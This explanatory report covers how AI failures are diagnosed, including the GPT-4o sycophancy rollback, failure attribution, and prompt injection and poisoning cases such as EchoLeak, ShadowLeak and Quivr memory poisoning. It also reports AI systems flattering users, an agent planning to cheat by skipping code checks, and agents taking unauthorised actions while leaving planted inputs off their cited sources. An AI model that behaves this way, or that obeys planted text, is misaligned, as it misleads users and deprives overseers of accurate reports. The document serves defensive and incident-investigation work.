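On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Researchers call this tendency to please users "sycophancy". According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

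The fault came from training, in which OpenAI scores a model's responses with a mixture of reward signals and adjusts the model to make high-scoring responses more likely. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that this and other changes had looked beneficial individually. The company believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check.

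The update generally did well in OpenAI's standard tests and in an A/B test, in which a small share of users tried the new version. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. Four of them said that users in the A/B test preferred the new version's responses and were more likely to return to it daily.

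These results were less reassuring than they seemed, because user approval was part of both the model's training and its testing. A model that had learned to win approval through flattery could do well in both. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process, although Anthropic had developed one in 2022.

Before the release, some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off, but the company decided that the positive response from users mattered more. It later called this the wrong decision. OpenAI writes that its hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy, but three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had created a Slack channel to discuss that problem. If they are right, OpenAI released the model even though some of its staff had identified the specific fault.

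Users complained almost as soon as OpenAI released the update. By Sunday 27 April, the company had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended, and late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began a rollback, which took about 24 hours.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI rolled back to a version from late March that was also sycophantic. It did not go further back because that would have lost improvements in mathematics, science and coding. Company leaders had received strange emails in March from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as nobody ever had. OpenAI recognised the sharp increase in sycophancy in April within days, but it had been slower to recognise the milder form.

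OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before releases and to let behaviour problems block a launch even when the metrics look good. It also planned to let volunteers try some models early and to announce even small updates.

### Why some faults lasted longer

The table shows how long each fault lasted, counted from its introduction to the main fix. Some customers waited longer because the fixes took time to reach every platform.

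| Fault | Began | Main fix | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests sent to the wrong servers | 5 August 2025 | 4 September | 30 days |
| Corrupted output | 25 August 2025 | 28 August (Opus), 2 September (Sonnet 4) | 3 to 8 days |
| Likeliest token dropped | 26 August 2025 | 4 September (Haiku 3.5), 12 September (Opus 3) | 9 to 17 days |
| Lower default effort | 4 March 2026 | 7 April | 34 days |
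| Earlier reasoning discarded | 26 March 2026 | 10 April | 15 days |
| Brevity instruction | 16 April 2026 | 20 April | 4 days |
| Flattering GPT-4o update | 24 April 2025 | 28 to 29 April | about 5 days |

Detection time is harder to establish, because a company can know about complaints long before it accepts that they point to a fault. In 2025, Anthropic opened an investigation roughly three weeks after the routing bug began. In 2026, it began looking into complaints within days of lowering the effort setting, but took another month to decide that the change was a mistake. OpenAI took about two days to detect the problem after its update had reached everyone.

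OpenAI's problem was easier in some respects because it had made one release to all its users, the new behaviour was obvious in ordinary conversation, and an earlier version was ready to use. Anthropic's faults affected different groups at different times. They also overlapped, so fixing one did not stop the complaints. A Claude Code user whose effort setting went back to high on 7 April could run into the caching bug for three more days, and might reasonably conclude that the fix had failed.

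Too few of the tests could detect the faults that occurred. Some were too small to distinguish a slight drop in quality from noise. Others measured the wrong thing or left out common conditions, such as a session resumed after a break. Better tests would not have prevented every failure, because Anthropic and OpenAI each released a change despite some evidence of a problem. Anthropic's tests had shown that medium effort gave slightly worse results, and OpenAI's testers had voiced doubts about GPT-4o.

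Privacy rules slowed Anthropic's investigation, but access to conversations only helps investigators who know what to look for. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI's investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material, but not yet for signs of psychological distress. Users who report a bad conversation can help with both problems, because they give engineers permission to read it and show them where to start. Anthropic says such reports helped it find the causes in both of its cases.

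Complaints are still hard to interpret, because a popular product always receives some. Even a clear pattern may look too trivial to investigate. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that ChatGPT's use of the word "goblin" rose by 175% after the release of GPT-5.1 in November 2025. The company was not especially alarmed. Months later, it discovered that the training for an optional "Nerdy" personality had rewarded metaphors about creatures. By then it had already started training GPT-5.5, which showed the same pattern.

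Anthropic's 2025 remedies may have worked for the layer they were meant to protect. In 2026 the company could immediately confirm that its servers were running the models properly. The new faults were in other parts of the product, where Anthropic's tests were weaker.

### Faults without a postmortem

Published postmortems are a selected sample, because a company is most likely to write one when many customers have complained and it has found a cause it can explain. The company also writes the account itself. For example, many Claude Code users suspected that Anthropic was saving scarce computing power. Anthropic says it never intentionally degrades its models, but outsiders cannot check its motives for a change that also saves computation.

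A company may publish only a few lines about a fault it fixes quickly. IsDown's *Degraded outputs quality from Haiku 4.5* (2025) reproduces a short notice from Anthropic about a fault in November 2025 that lasted about 20 hours. Including cases like this would make providers look faster, while including faults that nobody has found would make them look slower. The Microsoft records that Chen and colleagues studied are less selective. They also show a difficulty with making alarms more sensitive, because the false alarm rate was already 11.0% for generative AI services, against 3.8% for other services.

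An investigation can also end without finding an important fault. In autumn 2025, users complained that Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, had become worse, although neither the company's own use nor its main metrics showed a problem. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) describes how OpenAI assigned a team to investigate full time, moved all staff to the same setup as customers and removed more than 60 optional settings from the software. The team found several small faults, including one that made the model switch languages mid-answer, but no large one.

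A user, johnzfitch, later found another fault, which he describes in *Ghost in the Codex Machine*. A version of Codex released on 1 October 2025 silently removed settings that tell programs where to find their software libraries. For users with certain setups, calculations still ran but took much longer, eleven times as long in one benchmark. He reported the cause on 8 January 2026, 99 days after the release and more than two months after OpenAI published its findings. OpenAI fixed it the next day.

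An insurer would have had much less evidence of a fault than any of these companies. If it had used Sonnet 4 through Amazon's cloud service in August 2025, it could not have seen which server handled a claim. The routing bug affected only 0.18% of requests there at its peak, or fewer than two in every 1,000 claims, so the insurer would have had little chance of noticing a pattern. The Claude Code faults of 2026 would not have reached a claims assistant that used the model directly. But an insurer that writes its own harness can introduce the same kinds of fault, for instance by shortening the assistant's letters or trimming its memory, and it will usually have fewer tests and fewer users to reveal them.

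## Why the cause of an AI failure is hard to establish

Anthropic could undo a change to its Sonnet 4 servers without reproducing the bug there, because it ran the servers and had already confirmed the bug in another model. A deployer usually has less information, and may know that an output was wrong but not whether to rewrite an instruction, repair a database or complain to its provider.

### Running the failure again

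Engineers prefer to confirm a cause by reproducing the fault, changing one thing and checking whether the fault goes away. This is often difficult with a language model. Its output is partly random, the arithmetic behind the output varies between runs, the documents and memory it used may have changed, and the provider may have replaced the model.

The randomness is deliberate, and a setting called temperature controls it. At a temperature of zero, the server always picks the most likely token, so the same input should give the same output.

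Rerunning a prompt often doesn't reproduce the original output, even when the model is set to always choose the most likely token. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces this to rounding. Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add them can change the result. If a program adds 0.1 to 100 billion billion and then subtracts 100 billion billion, it gets 0, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding. If it subtracts 100 billion billion from itself first and then adds 0.1, it gets 0.1. A model's server does a huge number of additions for each token. It also processes many customers' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects how it divides up the additions. A busy server may therefore add the same numbers in a different order from a quiet one and get a slightly different result. This usually makes no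 difference to the text, but when two tokens are almost equally likely, it can change which one the model chooses, and every later token depends on that choice.

To measure the effect, Thinking Machines Lab asked a large open-weight Qwen model to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at a temperature of zero. It got 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. They split at the next token, where 992 went on to say that Feynman was born in "Queens, New York" and eight said "New York City". Both are true, so this split is harmless. A split may matter more when a model assesses a borderline insurance claim, because "approve" and "refuse" could be almost equally likely.

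Thinking Machines Lab then made the server add in the same order whatever the batch size, and all 1,000 answers came out identical. In a separate test on a smaller model, the change lengthened a job from 26 seconds to 42. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports a smaller average slowdown of about 34% for a similar fix. Only the operator of the servers can make this change, so an insurer that rents its model cannot.

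This affects agents built on some models more than others. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) gave agents 20 questions, five times each, at a temperature of zero. Agents built on Llama 3.1 70B took an average of 2.3 different sequences of actions per question, and those built on GPT-5 took 1.4. Agents built on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro took the same actions every time. The test was small, but it suggests that an engineer should try a replay before ruling it out. The researchers also found that their cloud service largely ignored the temperature they set for Gemini unless they also specified a second setting. An accurate record of a request's settings may therefore not show how the server used them.

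If an engineer retypes a customer's question or tidies it up, the new output is harder to compare with the one the customer received. In *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026), the older model GPT-4o mini, run at temperature zero, gave distinct outputs in about 24% of runs when the input was identical and in 57% when the researchers altered it.

The agent's surroundings change too. If the claims department corrects a policy document on Tuesday, a replay on Thursday will use the corrected version and may give the right answer. An agent with a memory may have saved notes during the failed run that affect the next one. Its tools may also return different results. If the customer's record now shows that the company has already paid her, the agent may sensibly decline to pay again. A faithful replay therefore needs the documents and tool replies from the original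 run, which is possible only if somebody stored them.

The original model may also be unavailable. *Belief-State Engine* (2026), a paper on planning by agents, lists unannounced model updates and changes to the provider's low-level code among the reasons identical requests give different outputs. Its researchers limited the problem by fixing the model version where the provider allowed it and running the tests they wanted to compare on the same day. An insurer that learns of a mistake three months later can no longer run same-day comparisons, and if the provider has withdrawn the version, it cannot run the original model at all. It could still run an open-weight model if it had kept a copy.

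An engineer who still has the inputs and the model can replay the case to measure how often the failure recurs. A single replay that gives the right answer proves very little, because a rare error may take hundreds of replays to appear even once. Finding a rare error by reading random outputs may also take hundreds of tries, but replays take much less work because the engineer already knows the right answer to the case and can often have a program check the results.

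### One wrong refund and five possible causes

Suppose the insurer also uses an agent to handle cancellations. A customer who paid £480 for a year's home insurance cancels after nine months. The insurer gives full refunds only to customers who cancel within 14 days, so she should get back £120 for the three unused months. The agent refunds the full £480.

| Possible cause | How it could lead to the full refund | Record that would separate it from the others |
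|---|---|---|
| Model | The agent had the right rules and dates but still chose £480 | A complete trace in which every input is correct |
| Standing instructions | Somebody had added a line about keeping departing customers happy | The exact instructions sent with the request, and a dated history of edits |
| Stale document | The harness fetched last year's rules, which were more generous | The text that the harness fetched, and the rules in force that day |
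| Tool error | The policy database returned the wrong start date, so the policy looked three days old | The database's reply to the agent, and the customer's original contract |
| Planted text | The customer's letter contained hidden text telling the agent to refund everything | The letter exactly as the model received it, including text that people cannot see |

No single record is enough to show that the model caused the failure. Engineers can blame the model only after ruling out the other four causes, so a company that did not store the fetched rules or the database's reply has no good grounds for blaming the model either.

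The records narrow the list of possible causes, and replays can test those that remain. *CARE* (2026), a paper on customer-service agents, recommends collecting the full trace, the instructions and tool definitions in force at the time, and any recent changes to them. Engineers then replay the case several times, changing the model, the instructions and the tools one at a time. A recent edit to the instructions is a good lead, but the timing alone does not prove that the edit caused the failure.

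Suppose the agent gives the full refund in 70 of 100 replays that use the original inputs and a dummy payment tool, so that nobody gets paid again. When the engineers replace last year's rules with the current ones, the number falls to 2. The outdated rules explain most of the problem, but something else occasionally causes the same mistake.

When replays cannot isolate a cause, *CARE* keeps the label "unknown" or lists several causes. This avoids the damage a wrong label can do. If the insurer blames the model for a fault in the database, it may instruct the agent to work around bad dates. The refunds will improve, but the database will keep giving bad dates to every other program that uses it.

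An AI failure often has several causes. Hidden text in a letter leads to a refund only if the harness passes it on and the model acts on it. Ezell and colleagues treat an incident as a chain of causes that runs from the design of the system, through the circumstances of the task, to an error in what the agent understood or decided. The agent's error comes last and is the easiest to see, but earlier causes usually made it possible. Different people can also fix different causes. The insurer could start removing hidden text from letters immediately, but only the provider can train the model to resist it.

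Even a complete trace shows only what came before the refund. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 71 works, distinguishes the information that influenced an agent's decision from the information that justified it. A false note in the agent's memory could cause a refund without justifying it. The survey also found that few systems report any protection against tampering with their traces. This matters most when the suspected cause is an attacker, who may also have had access to the logs.

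### Finding the faulty step

The refund agent might take six or seven steps, all of which a person can read, but other agents take hundreds or work in teams that exchange messages. Researchers have therefore tested whether AI models can read the log of a failed run and find the step where it went wrong, a task called failure attribution.

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) provides the usual baseline. Its dataset, Who&When, contains 184 failures from 127 systems in which several agents work together. Three experts marked the agent responsible for each failure and the decisive error. The decisive error is the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned failure into success, provided the run continued properly from there.

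Even experts needed about 84 hours in total, or 27 minutes per failure, to identify which agent had caused each task to fail, and they were initially unsure about 15% to 30% of their answers. In many runs several agents had made mistakes, and deciding which one had caused the failure was partly a matter of judgement.

Zhang and colleagues then gave the logs to language models in three ways: all at once, one step at a time, and by repeatedly asking which half contained the error. The best accuracy was 53.5% for naming the right agent and 14.2% for naming the right step. On the only hand-built system in the collection, no method found the right step in more than 8.77% of cases.

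Results have improved a lot since then. *FALAT* (June 2026) follows the dependencies between steps to locate the source of an error. On the same collection, it found the exact step in 46.0% of runs by automatically generated teams of agents and 29.1% of runs by the hand-built system. Part of the improvement comes from better models. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 38.8% and 18.9% without the method.

Errors in long runs are still difficult to locate. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) tested six leading models in September. GPT-5.5 found the exact faulty step in 21.9% of software engineering runs and came within three steps of it in 48.7%. Narrowing a 200-step log to seven steps would help an engineer, but about half the time the error would be outside those seven. The models were better at telling whether a run had failed than at finding where.

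Models are also much better at writing a convincing explanation than a correct one. In *Fine-MFA* (2026), a November test with agents that handle images as well as text, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 75.71 out of 100 for supporting its diagnosis with evidence from the log, but only 39.26 for locating the original error. Its accounts of how the error spread scored 84.92 for being supported by the evidence, but 2.91 for linking the right events to each other. An engineer who reads such an account will find real quotations from the log, and may reasonably but wrongly take them as confirmation that the account is correct.

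Some of these scores may overstate or understate what the models can do, because good test data is hard to make. Who&When Pro, the successor to the 2025 collection, has 12,326 failed runs. *ReCast* (2026) explains that they were made by inserting one error into each of many successful runs and keeping the runs that then failed. The cause of each failure is therefore known, but an inserted error may be easier to spot than a natural one. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) found evidence of this in another collection, which mixes the two kinds. A simple program that read each turn in isolation matched GPT-4.1 overall because it did better than GPT-4.1 on the inserted errors and worse on the natural ones, so a high score on such data does not show that a model followed the run from step to step.

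There may also be no single step that caused the failure. *DeFA* (2026) notes that some runs in Who&When Pro have several acceptable answers. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) looked for the earliest database change that made success impossible, and found that most of the failures it studied had none, because the agent had left out something it needed to do. For example, if the insurer's agent closes a cancellation without paying any refund, every step in the log may be correct.

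The larger limitation for a deployer is that finding the faulty step does not establish what caused it. All five explanations of the wrong refund end at the same step, where the agent sends £480 to the payment tool. A good attribution method might identify an earlier step, where the harness fetched the old rules or the database returned the wrong date. It could not trace the failure to a bad line in the standing instructions, because that line was there before the first step. These methods can save an engineer reading time, but she still needs the records and replays to decide what to fix.

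### Correct answers without evidence

An investigator who reaches a finding sometimes also has to prove it, for instance to a regulator, a court or a customer who disputes it. *Correct Answers, Unsupported Findings* (Yun, Kim and colleagues, October 2026) tested whether language models distinguish between reaching a finding and proving it when they reconstruct events from an agent's logs.

The logs came from agents in a simulated bank. The researchers had asked each agent to write a short explanation before each action and list the inputs it relied on, using labels such as "in-3". In one case the agent read a bill, sent money to the account number printed on it, and cited in-3. A separate table recorded that in-3 meant the bill. Without the table, an investigator can see that the account number appears on the bill and guess that in-3 means the bill, but cannot confirm it.

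Two models, GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 4.6, read 64 such cases and reported which earlier records the agent had cited. They could also answer that the evidence was insufficient, which was the only justified answer in 28 cases when the researchers withheld the table. Sonnet still made a definite claim, such as naming a source, in 26 of those 28 cases, and Luna did so in 21. The full records showed that 22 of Sonnet's unsupported claims and 12 of Luna's were correct.

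An accuracy test would have counted Sonnet's 22 lucky answers as correct. An investigator could not have told them from the four wrong ones, because Sonnet presented them all as findings. Checking whether two models agree does not solve the problem either, because Luna and Sonnet gave the same correct but unsupported answer in 11 cases.

With the table, Sonnet gave a correct and properly supported answer in 24 of the 28 cases, and Luna in 21. Across all 64 cases, each gave 15 answers that the evidence did not justify, while a simple program that matched text and looked up labels gave none. Yun and colleagues studied 13 tasks in one simulated bank and deliberately removed the table, so their figures do not show how often real logs lack such links. Still, the results fairly clearly support storing the links between labels and documents along with the documents, and using ordinary software for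 any question that a lookup can answer.

### The model's own account

The agent's explanation for the wrong refund may not give the real cause, though asking it why it paid £480 is the quickest way to investigate. It will nearly always give a reason, usually one that sounds sensible, but the model generates that reason as it does any other text, by predicting what should come next. It has no stored record of the calculations that led to the refund. In a new session, it has only the transcript to work from, and if the provider has updated the model in the meantime, the explanation comes from a different model.

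Explanations written at the time of the action are not necessarily more useful. Yun and colleagues measured how well the two models could find every earlier record that contained a particular value, such as an account number. Luna succeeded in 60 of 64 cases with the tool log alone, and in 55 when it also had the agent's explanation and list of sources. Sonnet succeeded in 64 cases with the log alone and 63 with the additional material. The explanations did not help, but the differences are too small to show harm.

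The same team also ran 54 tests in which the agent encountered planted text. The agent took an unauthorised action in four of them, and each time its list of sources for that action omitted the input containing the planted text, although in two of the four it had cited that input earlier in the run. An agent's list of sources can therefore omit the document an investigator needs to see, but four incidents with one small model on one task cannot show how common this is.

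The model's written reasoning, if the deployer can get it, is a better source of leads. Ezell and colleagues describe a test in which an OpenAI agent's reasoning plainly showed that it planned to cheat by skipping checks on its code. They also cite evidence that penalising such thoughts in training can teach a model to hide them while it continues to misbehave. A mention of an odd sentence in the customer's letter in the refund agent's reasoning would therefore give the insurer a lead, but the insurer should check the letter even without one.

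### AI agents as investigators

Despite these weaknesses, many companies now use AI agents to work out why their software has failed. An agent can search logs, compare recent changes and test several explanations before an engineer begins to investigate. Boris Tane, who has started a company to build such agents, argues that they should be the first to respond to every alert. Hochstein (2026), in *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, quotes his proposal that software should investigate its own incidents, fix what it can and call a person "only when it hits something genuinely novel".

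Lorin Hochstein, who writes about failures in complex software, expects AI agents to repair live systems successfully in many cases, and this is part of his worry. To fix problems, agents need permission to change those systems without asking. He expects that they will one day face an incident too complicated for them and make it worse by attempting a repair instead of calling for help. The people who eventually step in will have to understand both the original fault and everything the agents have done since, perhaps while the agents are still making changes. Hochstein compares this to air accidents in which automatic controls behaved in ways the pilots did not expect. He also points to a recent security incident at OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in which agents pursued their goals in ways no reasonable colleague would have.

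The disagreement is largely about whether an agent can recognise when a problem is beyond its ability. There is little direct evidence, but the bank study is discouraging. Sonnet could answer that it lacked the evidence, but did so in only 2 of the 28 cases where it should have. Diagnosing an outage is a different task, and an agent can often run another test instead of guessing. Still, a company should not assume that its agent will ask for human help when it needs it.

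In a survey published in October 2026, Splunk, a monitoring-software company owned by Cisco, questioned 2,050 IT and engineering staff in ten countries. Pogorelec (2026), in *AI agent observability is struggling to keep up with hallucinations*, reports that 62% frequently use agents to find the causes of failures. According to IT-Online's *Avoid the hidden costs of AI agents* (2026), 56% cannot measure things like the quality of a language model's responses. Pogorelec describes this group as unable to measure whether the agents are right, but IT-Online's description covers AI systems in general, not only the agents that diagnose faults.

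In Splunk's *State of Observability 2026*, 86% of respondents report that agents have shortened the time it takes to detect problems. This is weak evidence of a real improvement, because Splunk sells tools of this kind and respondents were judging their own teams. The 14% who said recovery had become slower are more informative. Pogorelec mentions one likely reason for the slowdown, the time engineers spend checking an agent's reasoning before they trust it, which some call the "verification tax". Teams that skip this checking will seem faster as long as the agent is right.

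Hochstein's scenario depends on agents that can make changes. An agent that can read logs but not change anything may still mislead an engineer or waste her time, but it cannot make an outage worse by attempting a repair. But in Grafana Labs' *The State of Observability, 2026*, another survey by a company that sells monitoring tools, 52% of 300 IT leaders were comfortable with letting AI fix incidents entirely on its own.

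An agent's diagnosis is also safer to rely on when a fix quickly shows whether it was right. If an agent attributes an outage to an expired key, an engineer can replace the key and see within minutes whether the service comes back. But replacing a stale document that the agent blamed for a wrong refund has no obvious effect, so a mistaken diagnosis can go unnoticed for months. For silent failures like this, the company should treat the agent's answer as a hypothesis and test it with replays.

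A company can also measure how accurately its agent diagnoses incidents by recording the agent's first diagnosis of each one and comparing it with the cause that engineers later confirm. The engineers have to confirm the cause independently, since an engineer who starts from the agent's answer may simply agree with it. A small firm will gather this evidence slowly because it has few incidents. If the agent was right about 30 of the year's 40 incidents, its true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 60% to 86%. That would justify reading the agent's suggestions first, but hardly letting it make repairs unsupervised.

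## Manipulation by attackers, and why it looks like normal use

One possible cause of the £480 refund was hidden text in the customer's letter. Unlike a stale document or a database error, hidden text is planted deliberately by someone who doesn't want it found. The insurer's security team has tools for catching intruders, but nobody had to break in, because the agent read a letter that the customer had sent.

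### How planted text works

In prompt injection, an attacker plants text in material that a model reads, and the model follows the text as an instruction. For a harmless example, suppose the owner of a gardening website adds a line in white letters on a white background, asking any AI that reads the page to end its response with a rhyme about tomatoes. A visitor who asks her assistant to summarise the page gets a good summary followed by a rhyme she didn't ask for, and she can't see where the rhyme came from.

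The attack works because the harness joins the standing instructions, the user's request and the web page into one text. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang, 2026) explains that nothing reliably marks where the instructions end and the data begin. Ordinary software can reject a date of birth that isn't a date, but a customer's letter can't be checked this way because it may legitimately contain almost any sentence.

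If the letter made the agent refund £480, the insurer's usual tools would record something like this:

| Tool | What it looks for | What it records |
|---|---|---|
| Email filter | Malware and links to known malicious sites | A letter from a real customer |
| Sign-in log | Stolen passwords and unusual locations | The agent's own account, with its normal permissions |
| Network monitor | Traffic to suspicious addresses | A successful request to the approved provider |
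| Payment system | Unknown payees and amounts over the limit | A refund to the customer who originally paid |

Every entry is accurate. The tools check who is acting and whether they have permission, and the agent did have permission to pay refunds.

Data theft can leave even less evidence. *ShadowLeak* was a flaw in ChatGPT's Deep Research, an agent that could read a user's Gmail and browse the web. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), a single email could make the agent search the inbox for sensitive information and send it to an attacker's website. The agent ran on OpenAI's servers, so the transfer might not appear in the user's browser or her employer's device logs. OpenAI fixed the flaw in August 2025, and there is no public evidence of victims.

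### Poisoned memory, documents and training data

Hidden text in a letter takes effect when the agent reads the letter. In a poisoning attack, the attacker changes something the system keeps, such as its memory, its reference documents or its training data, so the harm may come months later and affect somebody else.

*Backtracking Agent Applications Security Incidents* (Cai, Kim and Liu, 2026) examines an attack on Quivr, an open-source assistant. The attacker sent Quivr a message, which it saved in its chat history. In a later conversation, Quivr retrieved the message and used it to answer another user. The log of the later conversation shows the harm but not the attack. If an attacker edits a stored document directly, the application may have no record of the attack.

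Poisoned documents can affect one topic and leave the rest alone. *AttnTrace* (Wang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) tested an attack in which a few false texts about a chosen question reach the model along with genuine ones. GPT-5 gave the attacker's answer to 42% of the targeted questions, compared with 4% without the attack. An insurer that measures average accuracy across thousands of questions would hardly notice one poisoned answer. Another test used a narrower attack, in which planted memories affected a medical-records agent only when a request contained a trigger the attacker had chosen. A tester who didn't know the trigger could try the agent for months and find nothing wrong.

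Poisoned training data is the hardest kind of manipulation for a deployer to investigate. An attacker might publish web pages in the hope that a provider will collect them for its next model. An insurer could also poison its own fraud check by training it on old claims that a dishonest repair firm had got marked as genuine. The insurer can delete a bad document, but it has to retrain or replace a bad model. If the bad data went into the provider's model, the insurer will probably never see that data.

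Because of these delays, it matters how long a company keeps its records. If someone poisons the refund agent's memory in January and the first wrong payment goes out in June, an insurer that deletes traces after 90 days will have a record of the payment but not of how the malicious text got into the memory.

### What is known about real attacks

In April 2026, Google published the results of a search for prompt injections on the public web. It searched Common Crawl, an archive that takes monthly snapshots of two to three billion pages, for phrases typical of prompt injections. Google then used its Gemini model to classify whether each match was out of place on its page, and people checked the results. Most early matches were false alarms, such as articles that explain prompt injection.

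Many of the genuine injections were pranks, attempts to promote a business, or requests that AI systems leave the site alone. A small number were meant to steal data or delete files, but they were crude, and most seemed to be experiments or pranks by individual website owners. Google does not report that any of the injections succeeded. The malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google doesn't give the number of pages, so the increase could be a few pages or many.

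Some commentators have made the findings sound more alarming. *Indirect Prompt Injection Is Now a Real-World AI Security Threat* (Freestone, 2026) cites Google and the security company Forcepoint as reporting that attackers now use the technique against working AI systems and have stolen data and passwords as a result. Google's own post makes a weaker claim. Freestone is an executive at Kiteworks, which sells tools for controlling access to data. He is right, though, that such an attack involves no suspicious login or malicious program for ordinary security tools to detect.

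Khodayari and colleagues independently ran a similar search of 1.2 billion web addresses and found 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about eight affected pages per million addresses. Two other search services brought the total to 15,387. Only 13 of these were meant to extract secrets or other hidden information, while thousands were meant to protect a site's content or expose automated visitors. The researchers then ran 5,200 trials in which they asked 13 models to summarise pages containing injections. Smaller models followed the planted instructions in up to 8% of trials when they received the page as plain text. When the input preserved the page's structure, the rate was between 0.2% and 1.1%.

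Both searches found that serious attempts are rare on public web pages, but they provide little evidence about attacks elsewhere. They could not cover private emails, customer letters or company documents, which are more useful to someone who wants to attack a particular business. Both also relied on lists of known phrases, so they were best at finding unsophisticated attempts.

The best-documented flaw, EchoLeak, affected Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers employees' questions using their company's messages and files. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes how an outsider could exploit it by sending an employee an email containing instructions for Copilot. When the employee later asked about a confidential matter, Copilot could retrieve the email along with internal documents and follow the instructions. Its answer would then cause the employee's own software to send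 confidential details to the attacker, without the employee clicking anything. The employee would see what looked like a broken image, and the answer would not mention the email.

Researchers at Aim Security found and demonstrated the EchoLeak flaw, and reported it to Microsoft in January 2025. Microsoft fixed it on its servers in May, and Aim published the details on 11 June. Reddy and Gujral call it the first real-world exploit of its kind, but Microsoft found no evidence that anyone had used it against customers. An attack could still have gone unnoticed if Microsoft's records did not reveal it.

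There are also reports of real attacks. The OECD's *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026) says that the security company Zscaler documented two active campaigns in July 2026 or shortly before. Attackers hid instructions in websites to make AI agents send payments and trust fake sites. The OECD summary, which an AI wrote from news stories, mentions financial losses but gives no amounts or victims, so the campaigns are better established than the losses. In an earlier case, cited by Wang and colleagues, the Japanese newspaper Nikkei found that researchers from 14 universities had hidden instructions in their academic papers to get favourable reviews from AI.

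### Who discovers these cases

Security specialists often claim that outside researchers discover most cases of manipulation, while the victims' own monitoring discovers few. The published cases fit this claim. The OECD's collection includes three further examples from 2026:

- Radware found a flaw in ChatGPT's memory and its connections to other services, according to the OECD's *ZombieAgent Vulnerability Enables Data Theft and Account Takeover in ChatGPT* (2026).
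- Capsule Security found that attackers could use public forms to extract company data from Microsoft and Salesforce agents, according to the OECD's *Prompt Injection Attacks Lead to Data Leaks* (2026).
- Varonis found that a specially made link could extract data from Microsoft Copilot and poison its memory, according to the OECD's *Microsoft Copilot Vulnerability Exposed Sensitive Data via AI Prompt Injection* (2026).

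Freestone describes GrafanaGhost, a flaw in the AI assistant of a popular monitoring tool. The assistant could follow instructions that an attacker had planted in the logs it read.

| Case | Who found it | What it was |
|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | Aim Security | Patched flaw |
| ShadowLeak | Security researchers | Patched flaw |
| ZombieAgent | Radware | Patched flaw |
| Microsoft and Salesforce agents | Capsule Security | Patched flaw |
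| Copilot link | Varonis | Patched flaw |
| GrafanaGhost | Noma Security | Patched flaw |
| Hidden text in academic papers | Nikkei | Attack |
| Fraudulent payments | Zscaler | Attack |

No victim's monitoring discovered any of these eight cases, but this is limited evidence against monitoring. Six of the cases were flaws with no confirmed victim, so no victim could have noticed them. Outsiders reported the other two, which were attacks. The sample is also biased, because security companies publicise their discoveries to attract customers, while a company that catches an attack on its own systems has good reasons to keep quiet.

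Nobody can therefore estimate how often attacks happen by counting published cases. The number of known flaws depends on how hard researchers look for them. The number of known victims depends on how many attacks succeed, how many of those the victims notice and how many they disclose. As a hypothetical example, if victims noticed one in ten successful attacks and disclosed one in five of those, each public case would represent 50 successful attacks. The real proportions could be much higher or lower.

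Incident databases can also exaggerate the harm. The OECD's monitor classed the Copilot flaw that Varonis found as an incident, partly because Varonis had demonstrated it, although the OECD's definition requires actual harm. The monitor's summary of ZombieAgent states that thefts had already occurred but identifies none. A company that uses such a database to estimate its risk should read the original reports before counting the entries.

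### Finding the planted passage

An investigator who has the exact text the model read can look for the passage that manipulated it. This may take a minute in a short letter, but software helps when searching a long document or a database of thousands of documents.

*PromptLocate* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for finding planted instructions in text that an investigator already knows to be contaminated. The method splits the text into pieces wherever two neighbouring words differ sharply in meaning, as measured by the numbers that a model uses to represent them. A model trained to recognise planted instructions then checks longer and longer stretches from the beginning of the text. The piece that first makes a stretch look contaminated is probably part of an instruction, so the program removes it and repeats the search until the rest looks clean.

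The attacker may also have planted material for the instruction to work on, such as a false product description. To find this, a small language model measures whether a suspect passage fits its surroundings:

score = log P(later text | earlier clean text) − log P(later text | earlier clean text + suspect passage)

Here P is the probability that the model assigns to the later text. A positive score means the suspect passage made the later text less likely, which suggests that the passage doesn't belong there. The program removes the passage if the detector also classifies the remaining text as clean.

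Jia and colleagues tested PromptLocate on seven language tasks, such as spam detection and summarising, with 4,900 contaminated texts for each of seven attacks. On average, at least 95% of the words it marked were planted, and it found at least 95% of the planted words. With simulated agents that used the workplace chat program Slack, it found only 73% of the planted words, but removing those words still cut the attack's success rate from 92% to 5%.

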